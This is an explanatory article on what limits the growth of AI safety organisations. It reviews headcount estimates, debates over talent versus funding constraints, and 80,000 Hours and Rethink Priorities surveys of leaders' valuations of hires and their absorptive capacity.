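# What limits AI safety organisations: the evidence on talent, funding, mentorship and operations

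## What a bottleneck is and how AI safety organisations get money and staff

AI safety organisations try to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes serious harm. They do technical research, test new models, develop and promote policy, and train people to do this work. Most of them are small, and many would like to grow. Their leaders and funders disagree about what stops the organisations from growing: too few suitable people to hire, too little money, too few senior staff to supervise junior staff, or too little capacity to run a larger organisation.

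Anyone who wants to help AI safety organisations has to judge what limits them. A donor with a million dollars needs to know whether a research group could turn the money into research or would leave it unspent because it couldn't find people to hire. A software engineer may be choosing between working at such a group and "earning to give", which means staying in a better-paid job and donating part of the salary. A training programme has to decide whether the field needs another hundred graduates or ten experienced managers. Much of the evidence comes from organisations that train people for the field, give them career advice or fund their work, and these organisations have a stake in the answer.

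### The organisations and the way in

The large AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety teams and fund them from revenue and investment. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute use public money to test models and advise officials. Nonprofits do much of the remaining work. METR, which former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes set up in 2022, measures what new models can do without human help. Policy groups include the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and Americans for Responsible Innovation in Washington. Other nonprofits do *field-building*, which means they run training programmes, give career advice and try to increase the number of people and organisations in the field.

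AI safety nonprofits sell little or nothing, so they depend on *funders*, the foundations and wealthy individuals who pay for the work. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A funder's *grantmakers* find possible grants, investigate them and recommend which to make. They have to judge both the quality of an organisation's work and its *absorptive capacity*, which is how much more money or staff it can use well in a given period.

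People usually enter the field by reading about the subject, joining a university group or taking a short course, and then applying for a *fellowship*. This is a fixed-term programme, usually lasting a few months, in which participants do supervised work and show employers what they can do. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects the projects offered by four fellowships: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. MATS is a large programme run by MATS Research, which also studies the field's hiring needs. Most such programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). However, they admit people only once or twice a year, have short application windows and reject most applicants. Participants leave with a finished piece of work and, with luck, a senior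 researcher who will vouch for them.

This path suits researchers better than *generalists*, whom organisations hire for operations, programme management, organisation-building and similar work. Organisations can often hire from outside the field for *hard operations*, meaning specialist functions such as finance and law. *Soft operations*, such as running a fellowship or managing talent, usually require someone who already knows the field, and few programmes train such people. Some groups, including Impact Academy, try to help experienced professionals move directly into AI safety from other fields.

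### How many people work in the field

The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025. Its author found AI safety organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, some 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400.

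The figure includes only people at organisations that the author recognised as AI safety organisations. A reader at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The figure also leaves out university researchers who do AI safety work but don't call it that. Other errors inflate the count. A reader at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there should have been counted. Apart Research, a small research organisation, appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

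Company teams are the largest source of doubt about the field's size. The 2025 tables list about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, and nobody at xAI. In March 2026, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported 373 safety staff at those four companies, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, produced the count by crawling LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It used a wide definition that included security work, temporary fellows and bug-bounty participants, but three of the companies still said the number was too low. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams. Using 373 instead of 105 would raise the estimate for the whole field from about 1,100 people to nearly 1,400.

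A better count may come from MATS Research, which in the spring of 2026 paid a contractor to find every organisation in the field and estimate its headcount and annual spending, mostly from public information. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), the contractor's account of the work, mentions a formal report that MATS was expected to publish later that year, and describes two problems that any such report will have to solve. Some funders hold leadership or advisory posts at several organisations they support, so a count by organisation can include the same person more than once. Some organisations also devote only part of their effort to AI. For Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, estimates of that part ran from 10 to 25 per cent. The public figures for late 2025 allow little more precision than "somewhat over a thousand people", but a field of that size is small enough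 that a dozen experienced people moving from research into management would be a noticeable change.

### Constraints on organisations and on the field

A *binding constraint* is the input that currently limits output, so more of it would raise output but more of the other inputs would not. An organisation or field is *talent-constrained* if suitable hires would raise its output more than money would, and *funding-constrained* if the reverse is true. *Constraints on effective altruism*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, illustrates the difference with two organisations of ten staff each. The talent-constrained one has $5 million a year and has spent a year failing to find anybody suitable. The funding-constrained one has under $1 million, can just cover its costs, and has had to turn away several good people who wrote asking for work.

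Talent and funding are only two of the possible bottlenecks. Peter Wildeford, who ran a research organisation, lists eight in *Eight Fundamental Constraints for Growing a Research Organization* (2024): researchers, money, worthwhile work to do, a sound strategy, managers, operations staff, time for new people to settle in, and a culture that survives growth. In the discussion below the piece, he adds that a strategy constraint is hard to notice, since an organisation with a bad strategy may not know it. Surveys that ask leaders what limits them could therefore miss this constraint. *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains that an organisation with a simple, scalable model and expensive, hard-to-find staff can lack both money and people, while another may have enough of both but be short of management.

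Much of the argument about bottlenecks goes wrong because people confuse one organisation's shortage with the whole field's. METR can relieve its own shortage by hiring a researcher from another safety nonprofit, but the field gains only if that person does more good at METR. Shortages also differ across the field. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) reports that independent safety organisations in China have almost no funding, and that its author met plenty of talented people in Beijing who would have liked to do this work full-time. An extra dollar or an extra graduate would have quite a different effect there than in Berkeley, so the claim that "the field is talent-constrained" is at best an average over such cases.

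Averages also mislead because a decision should depend on the effect of the next hire or grant. Even if researchers account for nearly everything an organisation achieves, one more researcher might not achieve much. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) says that a cause lacks a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would bring much more progress than additional funding equal to the worker's salary. The distinction matters when leaders say how highly they value their current staff. An organisation might pay a great deal to keep a recent recruit and still be right not to look for another, because a hiring round takes money and staff time and may end in a bad appointment.

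An organisation can struggle to find staff while rejecting hundreds of people, because few of its applicants may be suitable. In 2018, 80,000 Hours put the usual acceptance rate at 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire would then accept 3 to 30 per cent, and would still reject most of them. A companion article, 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018), also argues that hiring can be what holds an organisation back while its bar for any particular candidate stays high. Many rejections are therefore consistent with a shortage of suitable people but do not establish one, since the hiring standard may be wrong or the selection process may be poor at identifying who meets it.

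### Naik's objection: why not pay more?

Economists are suspicious of the word "shortage", because a buyer who cannot get something at the going price can usually offer more. In *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, Vipul Naik (2014) applied this reasoning to employers who said they would give up large sums to get an outstanding recruit, and asked why they did not offer that money as salary.

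Naik considered five explanations. The organisation may not have the cash, in which case he thinks "talent-constrained" is the wrong description. The people it wants may not exist, in which case it is wishing for something impossible. It may believe that the right person would work for little, or fear that unequal pay will upset existing staff. Finally, the organisation or its donors may have an irrational dislike of high salaries. Naik doubted that good people were absent, because people decide where to apply partly on what an employer is known to pay, so one with modest salaries may never hear from those it most wants.

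Some of the replies are unusually informative because they came from people who were doing the hiring. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, ranked staff morale first, aversion to high pay second and real scarcity third, and said he spoke from experience. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's chief executive, agreed with the order. He admitted that he had repeatedly resisted higher salaries and that his board had been right to want them in two cases. Another commenter, who writes as gwern, thought the shortage was of talent that employers can reliably recognise. Extra money does little to help employers recognise talent, and a high advertised salary may attract people who are mainly good at appearing talented.

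The morale reply holds even if nobody is envious. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that once an organisation is known to have paid one person a high salary, similar people will ask for the same, which weakens its position in every later negotiation. In its 2018 article, 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation that has ten staff on equal pay and must offer 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh. If fairness requires it to give everyone the same raise, the wage bill goes from 10 salaries to 12.1, so the eleventh person costs 2.1 times an original salary.

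There is some evidence on whether higher pay works, but none of it is decisive. Joey Savoie of Charity Science, a charity outside AI safety, reported in *Talent gaps from the perspective of a talent limited organization* (2017) that the charity had tried salaries from $10,000 to $50,000 without getting more of the applicants it wanted. He said $50,000 might still be too low, and it plainly was for anyone with a career in technology. METR is a better test. It had 35 staff in August 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Business Insider interview that the Chinese financial site 金融界 relayed in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Barnes, its chief executive, still named people as the limit, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026) also describes it as struggling to hire enough researchers despite the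 money it had raised. A nonprofit leader who tells the press that she can raise what she needs gives up an argument for donations, which makes the claim more believable. Whether even $503,000 is competitive depends on what AI companies offer the same people.

Evidence from ordinary firms also counts against the simplest version of the objection, because it suggests that a long-open vacancy is weak evidence that an employer is unwilling to pay more. Kellogg Insight's *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"* describes research on surveys of roughly 40,000 German businesses between 1993 and 2019. Longer searches were associated with higher wages, and the fastest-growing companies had the most trouble hiring.

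*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* proposes to reserve "talent constrained" for organisations that cannot fill their posts despite competitive pay, and argues that a lack of money often causes a lack of people. It also observes that low pay deters experienced people more, because they give up more income by moving and are more likely to have mortgages and dependants. A field that pays too little should therefore expect plenty of junior candidates and too few senior ones, which is the pattern many AI safety employers report. Money is the binding constraint wherever higher pay, at a level donors would fund, would bring in the missing senior people.

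### An invented example

A hypothetical organisation employs four senior researchers, each of whom can supervise three juniors well. It has money for 20 researchers in total, all paid equally, and 500 applicants for junior posts, many of them good.

The organisation's *mentorship capacity*, the number of juniors its senior people can supervise well, is 12. With four seniors and 12 juniors, the team stops growing at 16, leaving four salaries unspent. Neither a donation nor another 500 junior applicants would make it larger. A fifth senior researcher would make room for three more juniors, bringing the team to 20 and using up the budget. If a sixth senior then applied, the organisation could supervise a team of 24 but pay only 20 people, so money would be the bottleneck.

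If only nine of the 500 applicants are good enough, the constraint changes again. The team stops growing at 13 because it lacks suitable juniors, despite the many applications.

One could ask, as Naik does, why this organisation doesn't use its four spare salaries to attract a fifth senior. In this example, whether that would get it past the supervision limit depends entirely on what happens to everyone else's pay. Suppose the fifth senior would only come for double pay. If the newcomer alone gets it, two salaries remain for juniors and the team grows from 16 to 19. If the other four seniors get it too, the five seniors take up ten salaries, which leaves enough for only ten juniors, and the team shrinks to 15.

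The supervision limit, at least, also occurs in real organisations. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacked senior researchers who could mentor and supervise juniors.

The bottleneck in each of these cases can change. Suppose that during the year one of the invented organisation's 12 juniors learns to supervise. It then has five seniors and 11 juniors, and room for four more juniors, whom it can afford. Hiring them uses up the budget, so the organisation will need a donation to hire the next senior who applies, although a year earlier a donation would have been useless. A large grant could then make supervision the bottleneck again, by paying for 40 researchers when five seniors can supervise only 15 juniors. In a 2018 article, 80,000 Hours described a similar change at real organisations. Certain posts that would have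 been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good candidates that employers could not choose between the best of them. Organisations tend to describe what limits them over the next year or so, whereas a person deciding what to train for is, according to the same article, planning for the next five to twenty years.

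## Surveys of effective altruism organisations, 2016 to 2019

The earliest surveys of what holds AI safety organisations back covered effective altruism organisations in general. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many early AI safety organisations belonged to it, including MIRI and two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. 80,000 Hours had already taken a position on what limited the movement's organisations. It also advised people in the movement on their careers, so it had a practical reason to find out what the organisations needed.

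80,000 Hours had argued in 2015 that the movement worried too much about funding gaps and too little about talent gaps, and AI safety was one of its examples. FHI and CSER had recently raised large academic grants and might not find enough talented researchers to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Other wealthy funders were interested but thought too few people could do the work. 80,000 Hours doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested in the research. It also expected the imbalance to grow, because Open Philanthropy seemed to be planning to increase its grants from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, while the supply of people was not about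 to grow at a similar rate.

The same article proposed measuring the imbalance by asking leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions. Its later surveys of effective altruism organisations produced answers that were just as large and varied even more.

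### Four surveys in four years

80,000 Hours ran the first survey in August 2016, with 16 organisations. Four of them, MIRI, FHI, CSER and the small research group AI Impacts, worked wholly or partly on AI. Each organisation rated itself on a scale from 1 (mainly talent-constrained) to 5 (mainly funding-constrained). The average was 2.1, or 1.6 after weighting by size, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), so larger organisations rated themselves as more talent-constrained on average. The scale could not distinguish organisations short of both people and money from those short of neither, because both would have to choose the middle.

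Management teams spent about 12 per cent of their time on fundraising and 9 per cent on hiring, although they thought people were scarcer than funding. 80,000 Hours suggested that the right candidates might not exist, that the organisations might be putting too little effort into hiring, or that managers might be focusing on keeping the staff they had.

80,000 Hours replaced the single scale in August 2017 with separate ratings for talent constraint and funding constraint, each from 0 to 4. It collected most of the answers at the EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting in Oakland, California. Thirty-eight people responded, and six others it approached did not. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports an average of 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint.

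As a check, 80,000 Hours asked how much more good each organisation would do over the next three years with twice the funding, and how much more with twice the "quality-adjusted" pool of applicants. The median of 18 answers was 28 per cent for funding and 40 per cent for applicants. That agrees with the ratings, but the ranges overlap heavily. The middle 80 per cent of answers ran from 4 to 71 per cent for funding and from 22 to 86 per cent for applicants. The answers also don't help a donor much, because they leave out what it would cost to double either one.

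80,000 Hours also asked the respondents who felt the talent shortage most why they didn't pay more, a version of Naik's question. One guessed that raising salaries by 50 per cent would increase hiring by about 10 per cent but raise total costs by about 30 per cent, because existing staff would need the rise too. Another thought that qualified people "just don't really exist". A third said the difficulty was in coming to trust and train people, and thought there was no shortage of people who could eventually do the work. All three would presumably have called themselves talent-constrained, but the third needed mentorship capacity more than applicants.

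The 2018 survey repeated most of these questions. Thirty-seven people answered, about two-thirds of those approached, and the averages were 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) restates the 2017 averages as 2.6 and 1.1, so both constraints had apparently become slightly more severe. Many organisations reported that neither talent nor funding constrained them heavily. 80,000 Hours inferred that these organisations were either already at their best size or short of something else, such as insights or management capacity.

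The respondents also chose up to six types of talent that they would need more of over the next five years. For their own organisations, 20 chose operations, 20 chose management and 19 chose generalist researchers, who can investigate many different topics. Only 11 chose machine learning and AI expertise for their own organisation, but 19 thought the movement as a whole needed more of it. The gap was even larger for experts in government and policy, whom 7 chose for their own organisation and 23 chose for the movement. Leaders evidently thought that many of the most useful people would work elsewhere, but 80,000 Hours could not tell whether they meant in government, at outside policy groups or at organisations that did not exist yet.

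Such needs can change faster than a person can retrain. Seven of the 16 organisations wanted web developers in 2016, but in 2018 no respondent listed web development among the movement's needs.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organised the forum, led the survey in 2019. Gertler (2019) reports in *EA Leaders Forum* that 33 of the 56 people sent the survey replied. Both ratings now ran from 1 to 5, with a description at each end. A 5 for funding meant that the organisation was considering shrinking to avoid running out of money. A 5 for talent meant that it could not get any of the people it needed to grow, or was losing the good people it had. Gertler presents the scores as charts and found that they had changed very little in a year. He suggested that established organisations had found money and people at about the pace they needed them.

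The 2019 respondents could also describe other constraints in their own words, and ten of the 17 published comments mention management, mentoring or onboarding. One respondent said that better supervision and guidance on research priorities would allow the organisation to hire more researchers. Another said that learning to do new types of work and training people for it held them back much more than the availability of good candidates. The comments show that a choice between talent and money left out something many leaders thought important. They do not show that management mattered more than talent or money, because people with other constraints were more likely to comment.

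### Who answered

None of the four reports gives separate talent and funding scores for AI safety organisations, and few respondents came from such organisations. Eight of the 36 people listed in the 2017 report did: three from FHI, two from MIRI, and one each from AI Impacts, CSER and the AI company DeepMind. In 2018 there were eight out of 37, including the first respondents from OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. At least seven of the 33 respondents in 2019 came from AI safety organisations or AI companies, four of them from FHI.

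With these numbers of respondents, the averages are compatible with almost any view of the constraints on AI safety organisations. If all eight AI safety respondents in 2018 had rated their funding constraint at 3 out of 4, the other respondents could still have brought the average down to 1.5 without changing the median or percentiles that 80,000 Hours published.

The closest result to a separate one for AI comes from a 2018 question about how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add someone with particular abilities to the community immediately. For a person able to get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI, the median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, and the middle 80 per cent ran from $350,000 to $8.2 million. The median was $1.43 million for a person able to join an AI strategy team and $950,000 for a researcher on catastrophic biological risks. 80,000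 Hours warned that the figures depend on what each respondent thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would fund long-term causes that year, and others that it would fund global health thirty years later. The medians are therefore better evidence that leaders rated technical safety researchers highly than of how much anyone should pay for one.

Several respondents often came from the same organisation, and some of those organisations were unusual. Four of the 2018 respondents came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that expects to give away billions of dollars and is not short of funding. Even if all four gave funding a score of 0, leaving them out would raise the average only from 1.5 to 1.7. When 80,000 Hours weighted the 2017 answers by each organisation's budget, that also made little difference.

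Self-interest is harder to correct for. An employer may get more applicants by reporting a talent shortage, and loses nothing by doing so. 80,000 Hours also had an interest, since it had publicly argued that talent was scarce, ran the 2017 and 2018 surveys and supplied three respondents to each. However, a low score for funding constraint works against an organisation that asks the public for donations, and most respondents answered on condition of anonymity, so exaggeration probably does not explain the whole gap between the two scores. Haste may be a bigger problem, since many respondents in 2017 gave 1/x when one of the trickier questions asked for x.

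Selection affected all three surveys connected with the forum. In the comments on *EA Leaders Forum*, a CEA employee said that a small team had drawn up the 2019 invitation list and acknowledged that the event leaned towards people concerned with the long-term future. One reader calculated that London accounted for about half the respondents and the San Francisco Bay Area for about 30 per cent, and objected that organisations working on global poverty were missing. This lean is less of a problem for AI safety than it would be for global health, because AI was one of the main concerns of people focused on the long term. Established organisations also dominated the sample, which is a more serious problem for AI safety. Gertler himself expected newer and smaller organisations to face different constraints.

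80,000 Hours said that the similar results in 2018 gave it more confidence in the 2017 results. The similarity justifies only a little more confidence, because 80,000 Hours had emailed the 2018 survey to the previous year's participants and acknowledged that reading the earlier results might have influenced respondents. Similar answers from much the same people show that their opinions were stable, but not that they were right.

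### What a recent hire was worth

The most widely discussed numbers came from 2016, when 80,000 Hours asked organisations how much in donations would make them indifferent between hiring and not hiring the last person they had taken on. Twelve organisations answered, with a median of $307,000 and an average of $505,000. 80,000 Hours did not specify whether the donation was annual or a single payment. It later allowed for this by dividing by four, the number of years it assumed a person would stay in the job, so the median could be as low as $77,000.

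Later versions of the question specified three years and separated senior from junior staff. In 2018, respondents had to say how much money they would need to receive today to be indifferent to a typical recent hire having to stop working, for their organisation or anyone else, for the next three years. The figures below, for both years, are the ones 80,000 Hours gave in 2018.

| Type of hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Average | 90th percentile |
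|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.21 million |

The averages are close to useless. For junior hires, the 2017 average is higher than the 90th percentile, which is only possible if a few answers were enormous. For senior hires, the 2017 average was $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without one outlier, which implies that a single respondent answered around $100 million. The medians are steadier, but the median for senior hires tripled in a year when 80,000 Hours described the answers as very similar.

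A high figure is also ambiguous. The employee may be extremely productive, or the organisation may have so little use for more money that it would want a great deal of it in exchange for anything. The 2018 survey allows a rough test, because 80,000 Hours sent some of the questions to people working on animal welfare and global poverty. Six of them valued hires, with medians of $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the main sample's figures. But the nine who rated their constraints gave averages of 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the main sample's 3.8 and 2.5 when converted to the same scale.

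The two groups had only six and nine people, so they provide weak evidence, and the jobs may have differed. Still, they gave nearly the same ratings even though their valuations of staff relative to money differed more than tenfold. The ratings therefore do not measure a trade-off that matters to anyone deciding between donating and changing careers.

### Why organisations hired slowly

Readers soon noticed that organisations which valued a junior employee at several hundred thousand dollars were hiring few people and rejecting applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in October 2018 with *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*. It estimated that the surveyed organisations had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year, which was more than it might seem. It also argued that the survey did not measure the value of the next hire, because respondents had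 valued people whom their organisations had already paid to find, test and train, and who were known to be doing well in their jobs.

The survey's medians can illustrate why an organisation might value its staff highly yet hire slowly. At $3 million for three years, a senior employee's time is worth about $83,000 a month. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hiring round takes one month of that time, training the recruit takes two more, and half of recruits work out. The organisation would use $250,000 of senior time for an even chance of gaining a junior employee worth $450,000, an expected value of $225,000. The search would not be worth it, however much the organisation valued its present junior employee.

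The follow-up gives further reasons for hiring slowly, several of which concern *absorptive capacity*. The organisations were small, mostly with fewer than 30 staff, and a team that grows too fast becomes hard to coordinate. An organisation that decides it can take on only three people in a year will care a great deal about getting the best three, and will still turn away a good fourth candidate. Managers may need to supervise a newcomer for a long time before trusting them with important work. One bad hire can demoralise a team and undo the work of several good hires.

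These reasons explain the slow hiring, but they also weaken the case for taking the jobs. A commenter, Alex, pointed out that someone choosing between a job offer and earning to give needs to know how much value a new recruit would add, and that every hidden drawback of hiring reduces it. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours replied that if an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value, a recruit who adds $1 million increases its impact by only 10 per cent, so its managers may have better things to do than recruit. Alex answered that the recruit's net value is then $1 million minus whatever the managers would have achieved by doing those things instead, and could be zero.

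Alex made the stronger argument. Todd agreed that the survey figures leave out the staff time that hiring takes and that job-seekers should use a lower number, though he thought the difference was modest. He guessed that each hire takes a month of senior time, worth five months of a junior's, which would reduce a junior's three-year value by 14 per cent. In the invented example above, each hire takes three months of senior time and half the recruits fail, which wipes out the value. The surveys did not measure how long training took or how many recruits failed, so they cannot show which is closer to the truth.

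Job-seekers also need to subtract the value that the organisation's second choice would have produced. If the first choice would produce $500,000 of value a year and the second $400,000, the first adds only $100,000 by accepting the job, provided that the second would otherwise get it. The survey question was about losing the person's work altogether, so respondents were likely to give the larger figure.

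The member of 80,000 Hours who wrote the question defended it in the same discussion. He had thought that leaders could judge a current employee more reliably than they could remember an earlier expectation or forecast a future one, but he added that in retrospect the framing was "probably a mistake". 80,000 Hours later published *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which considers four possible explanations for the high figures, the first being that they are wrong, and does not choose between them. One reader who responded to the article thought it would be simpler to drop a question that needed so much clarification.

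### The dispute over "talent gap"

Much of the trouble came from the term "talent-constrained". Another commenter on the October 2018 follow-up pointed out that nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it could not use more funding at the moment, but people were calling organisations talent-constrained when they could not use the talent available. The commenter preferred "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck".

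A third commenter thought the phrase covered two different situations. Organisations would take almost anybody who could already run a research group or manage operations, because such people are rare and need little supervision. For junior posts, there would always be more good candidates than places, because mentorship capacity was limited. The commenter illustrated the danger of confusing the two with an imaginary 23-year-old management consultant called Alice. She hears that the organisations are looking for good people, gives up a promising career and ends up worse off, applying for one job after another.

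80,000 Hours addressed the confusion in November 2018 with a list of nine misconceptions and accepted part of the blame for them. The main correction in 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* is that fields lack specific skills, and hardly ever lack talent in general. For AI it named four kinds of people:

- machine-learning researchers who understand AI safety, especially those able to do work that defines the field;
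- people who can run the operations of an academic institute or a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff;
- strategy and policy researchers who can make sense of questions in a field that has not yet settled on its methods;
- people with enough policy experience to hold influential government positions.

Candidates for operations and government posts also had to understand and care about the long-term development of AI. Narrower requirements make a post harder to fill, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute. According to the list, many useful jobs were in universities, government and companies, which could employ far more people than the movement's own nonprofits.

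The best-known complaint came despite the clarification. In 2019 an unsuccessful applicant wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that 80,000 Hours and others had seemed to be saying that the long-term future matters most, that money is not the problem, and that "we really, really need people working on these things". *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by the blogger agent18, quotes the passage and notes that the post had a score of 277, the highest on the forum at the time. agent18 had drawn the same conclusion from years of reading 80,000 Hours. The score does not measure how many readers had made career decisions because of that message, but many evidently recognised it. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a response to the complaint, says the applicant had heard about talent gaps and assumed that a generally capable person would find it relatively easy to get a job at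 one of these organisations.

The misunderstanding also hurt employers. In the 2018 discussion, a commenter called Denise argued that long application processes are hardest on the strongest candidates, because they get furthest and have the best alternatives, and that discouraged applicants may leave the movement and shrink the pool for later years. Todd agreed that there was a trade-off, but said 80,000 Hours had also seen many people get jobs after almost not applying because they thought the competition was too strong. He did not know what the right balance was.

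In its list of misconceptions, 80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish their acceptance rates for each type of job, which would have helped Alice more than any average of leaders' ratings. It also said it would aim to replace "talent constraints" with more specific phrases. In April 2019 it added a note to its 2015 article and its 2017 and 2018 survey reports, warning that they might mislead anyone who had not read the clarifications.

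## Polls of leaders, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and early 2026, leaders answered three more polls about their needs. The published results don't include separate ratings of talent and funding constraints, which 80,000 Hours and CEA collected from 2017 to 2019. The 2024 poll covered skills, hires and money for effective altruism in general, not AI safety specifically. The 2025 and 2026 polls are closer to AI safety but contain much less about how leaders weigh people against money.

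### The 2024 Meta Coordination Forum

The Meta Coordination Forum is a later version of the EA Leaders Forum, where 80,000 Hours collected most of its answers in 2017. *michel's quick takes*, by a forum user, notes the change of name and describes the event as one for senior people at community-building and field-building organisations. According to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 post-event summary*, 39 people attended in 2024, and 25 of them answered a survey. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran the survey with CEA and 80,000 Hours, which both belong to the group the event serves. Rethink Priorities also sent a shorter version to other effective altruism organisations, but only seven people replied, and some questions got only five answers. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports both sets of results.

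Attendees rated, from 1 to 7, how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills to the movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, at 6.8, and philosophical training had the lowest, at 3.0. Management, government and policy expertise, and media experience also scored highly, while many technical skills scored lower. Attendees disagreed a good deal about most skills, but less about leadership, policy and operations.

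A high rating does not mean that a skill is scarce, because a valuable skill can be easy to find. The scores also depend on who attended. The organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on the movement's brand and funding, and had invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising, so the group was likely to value media experience.

Rethink Priorities also used the survey to ask again about the value of a hire, this time allowing for the runner-up who would otherwise get the job. It asked how much money would make up for hiring the second choice instead of the first, and how much for not filling the post at all. It also asked how much extra money would be as good for the whole community as gaining one person with the lifetime potential of a typical hire.

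| What the money would make up for | Junior, average | Senior, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The community not gaining such a person | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

Going by the averages, the advantage of hiring the first choice over the second is only about a third of the value of filling the post. The typical share may be smaller, since the median ratio of the value of filling the post to that advantage was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones.

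The median value of the second-choice candidate for a junior post was $95,000. Moss and Sleegers thought this might be about what it costs an organisation to make a hire. If so, many organisations would do about as well to leave a junior post empty as to give it to the runner-up. That supports the explanation 80,000 Hours gave in 2018 for why organisations that valued their staff so highly were turning good applicants away.

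The 2024 averages for an empty post are about a quarter (junior) and a fifth (senior) of what leaders gave in 2018. The 2018 question was about losing three years of a current employee's work, whereas the 2024 question did not specify a period, so the lower averages do not mean that staff had become less valuable. One respondent may have valued a year of work and another a whole tenure, which could partly explain why answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

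Rethink Priorities concluded from the community figures that a project would seem to justify a budget of $2 million a year if it brought in one person each year who was as good as a typical junior hire and would not have joined otherwise. Even a 10 per cent chance of such a recruit might justify $200,000. The community figures are the survey's highest valuations of a person, and they came from leaders whose organisations exist largely to recruit and support such people.

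Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and several said they might have answered differently with more time. Two attendees commented under the published results that they had felt rushed. One of them especially distrusted the money figures and suggested asking the same question in several ways to check whether people's answers agreed. One of the survey's designers replied that leaders had by then given very high valuations in response to several different wordings. He thought that if the valuations were misleading, social desirability was a more likely cause than confusion. Leaders may not like to put a low price on colleagues, and giving them a longer survey would not fix that problem.

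### What the Forum survey shows about money and AI safety

At CEA's request, the survey also asked respondents to imagine a very large new funder offering their organisation a one-year grant. They estimated how much the organisation could use before further spending became less than half as cost-effective as its spending at the time. The median answer was $5 million, and the total was $86.25 million across what works out to be 11 organisations. Rethink Priorities first averaged the answers of colleagues at the same organisation and removed one respondent who would have passed the money on to other groups. The median in the shorter survey was $1 million, probably because those organisations were smaller.

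These are estimates of how much funding the organisations could absorb, using a fairly generous threshold. They suggest that leaders of community-building organisations could still have used much more money, but they don't show whether another good hire would have helped them more. These organisations may also find money easier to absorb than research groups do, because they can spend it on events and advertising as well as staff.

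Answers to a question about outreach also suggest that these leaders still wanted donors. They ranked wealthy individuals first. The median respondent thought outreach to this group was worth 7.5 times as much as outreach to undergraduates at the top 20 universities, compared with 5 times for current policymakers. However, the event was partly about fundraising, and Moss and Sleegers warn that this may have influenced the result.

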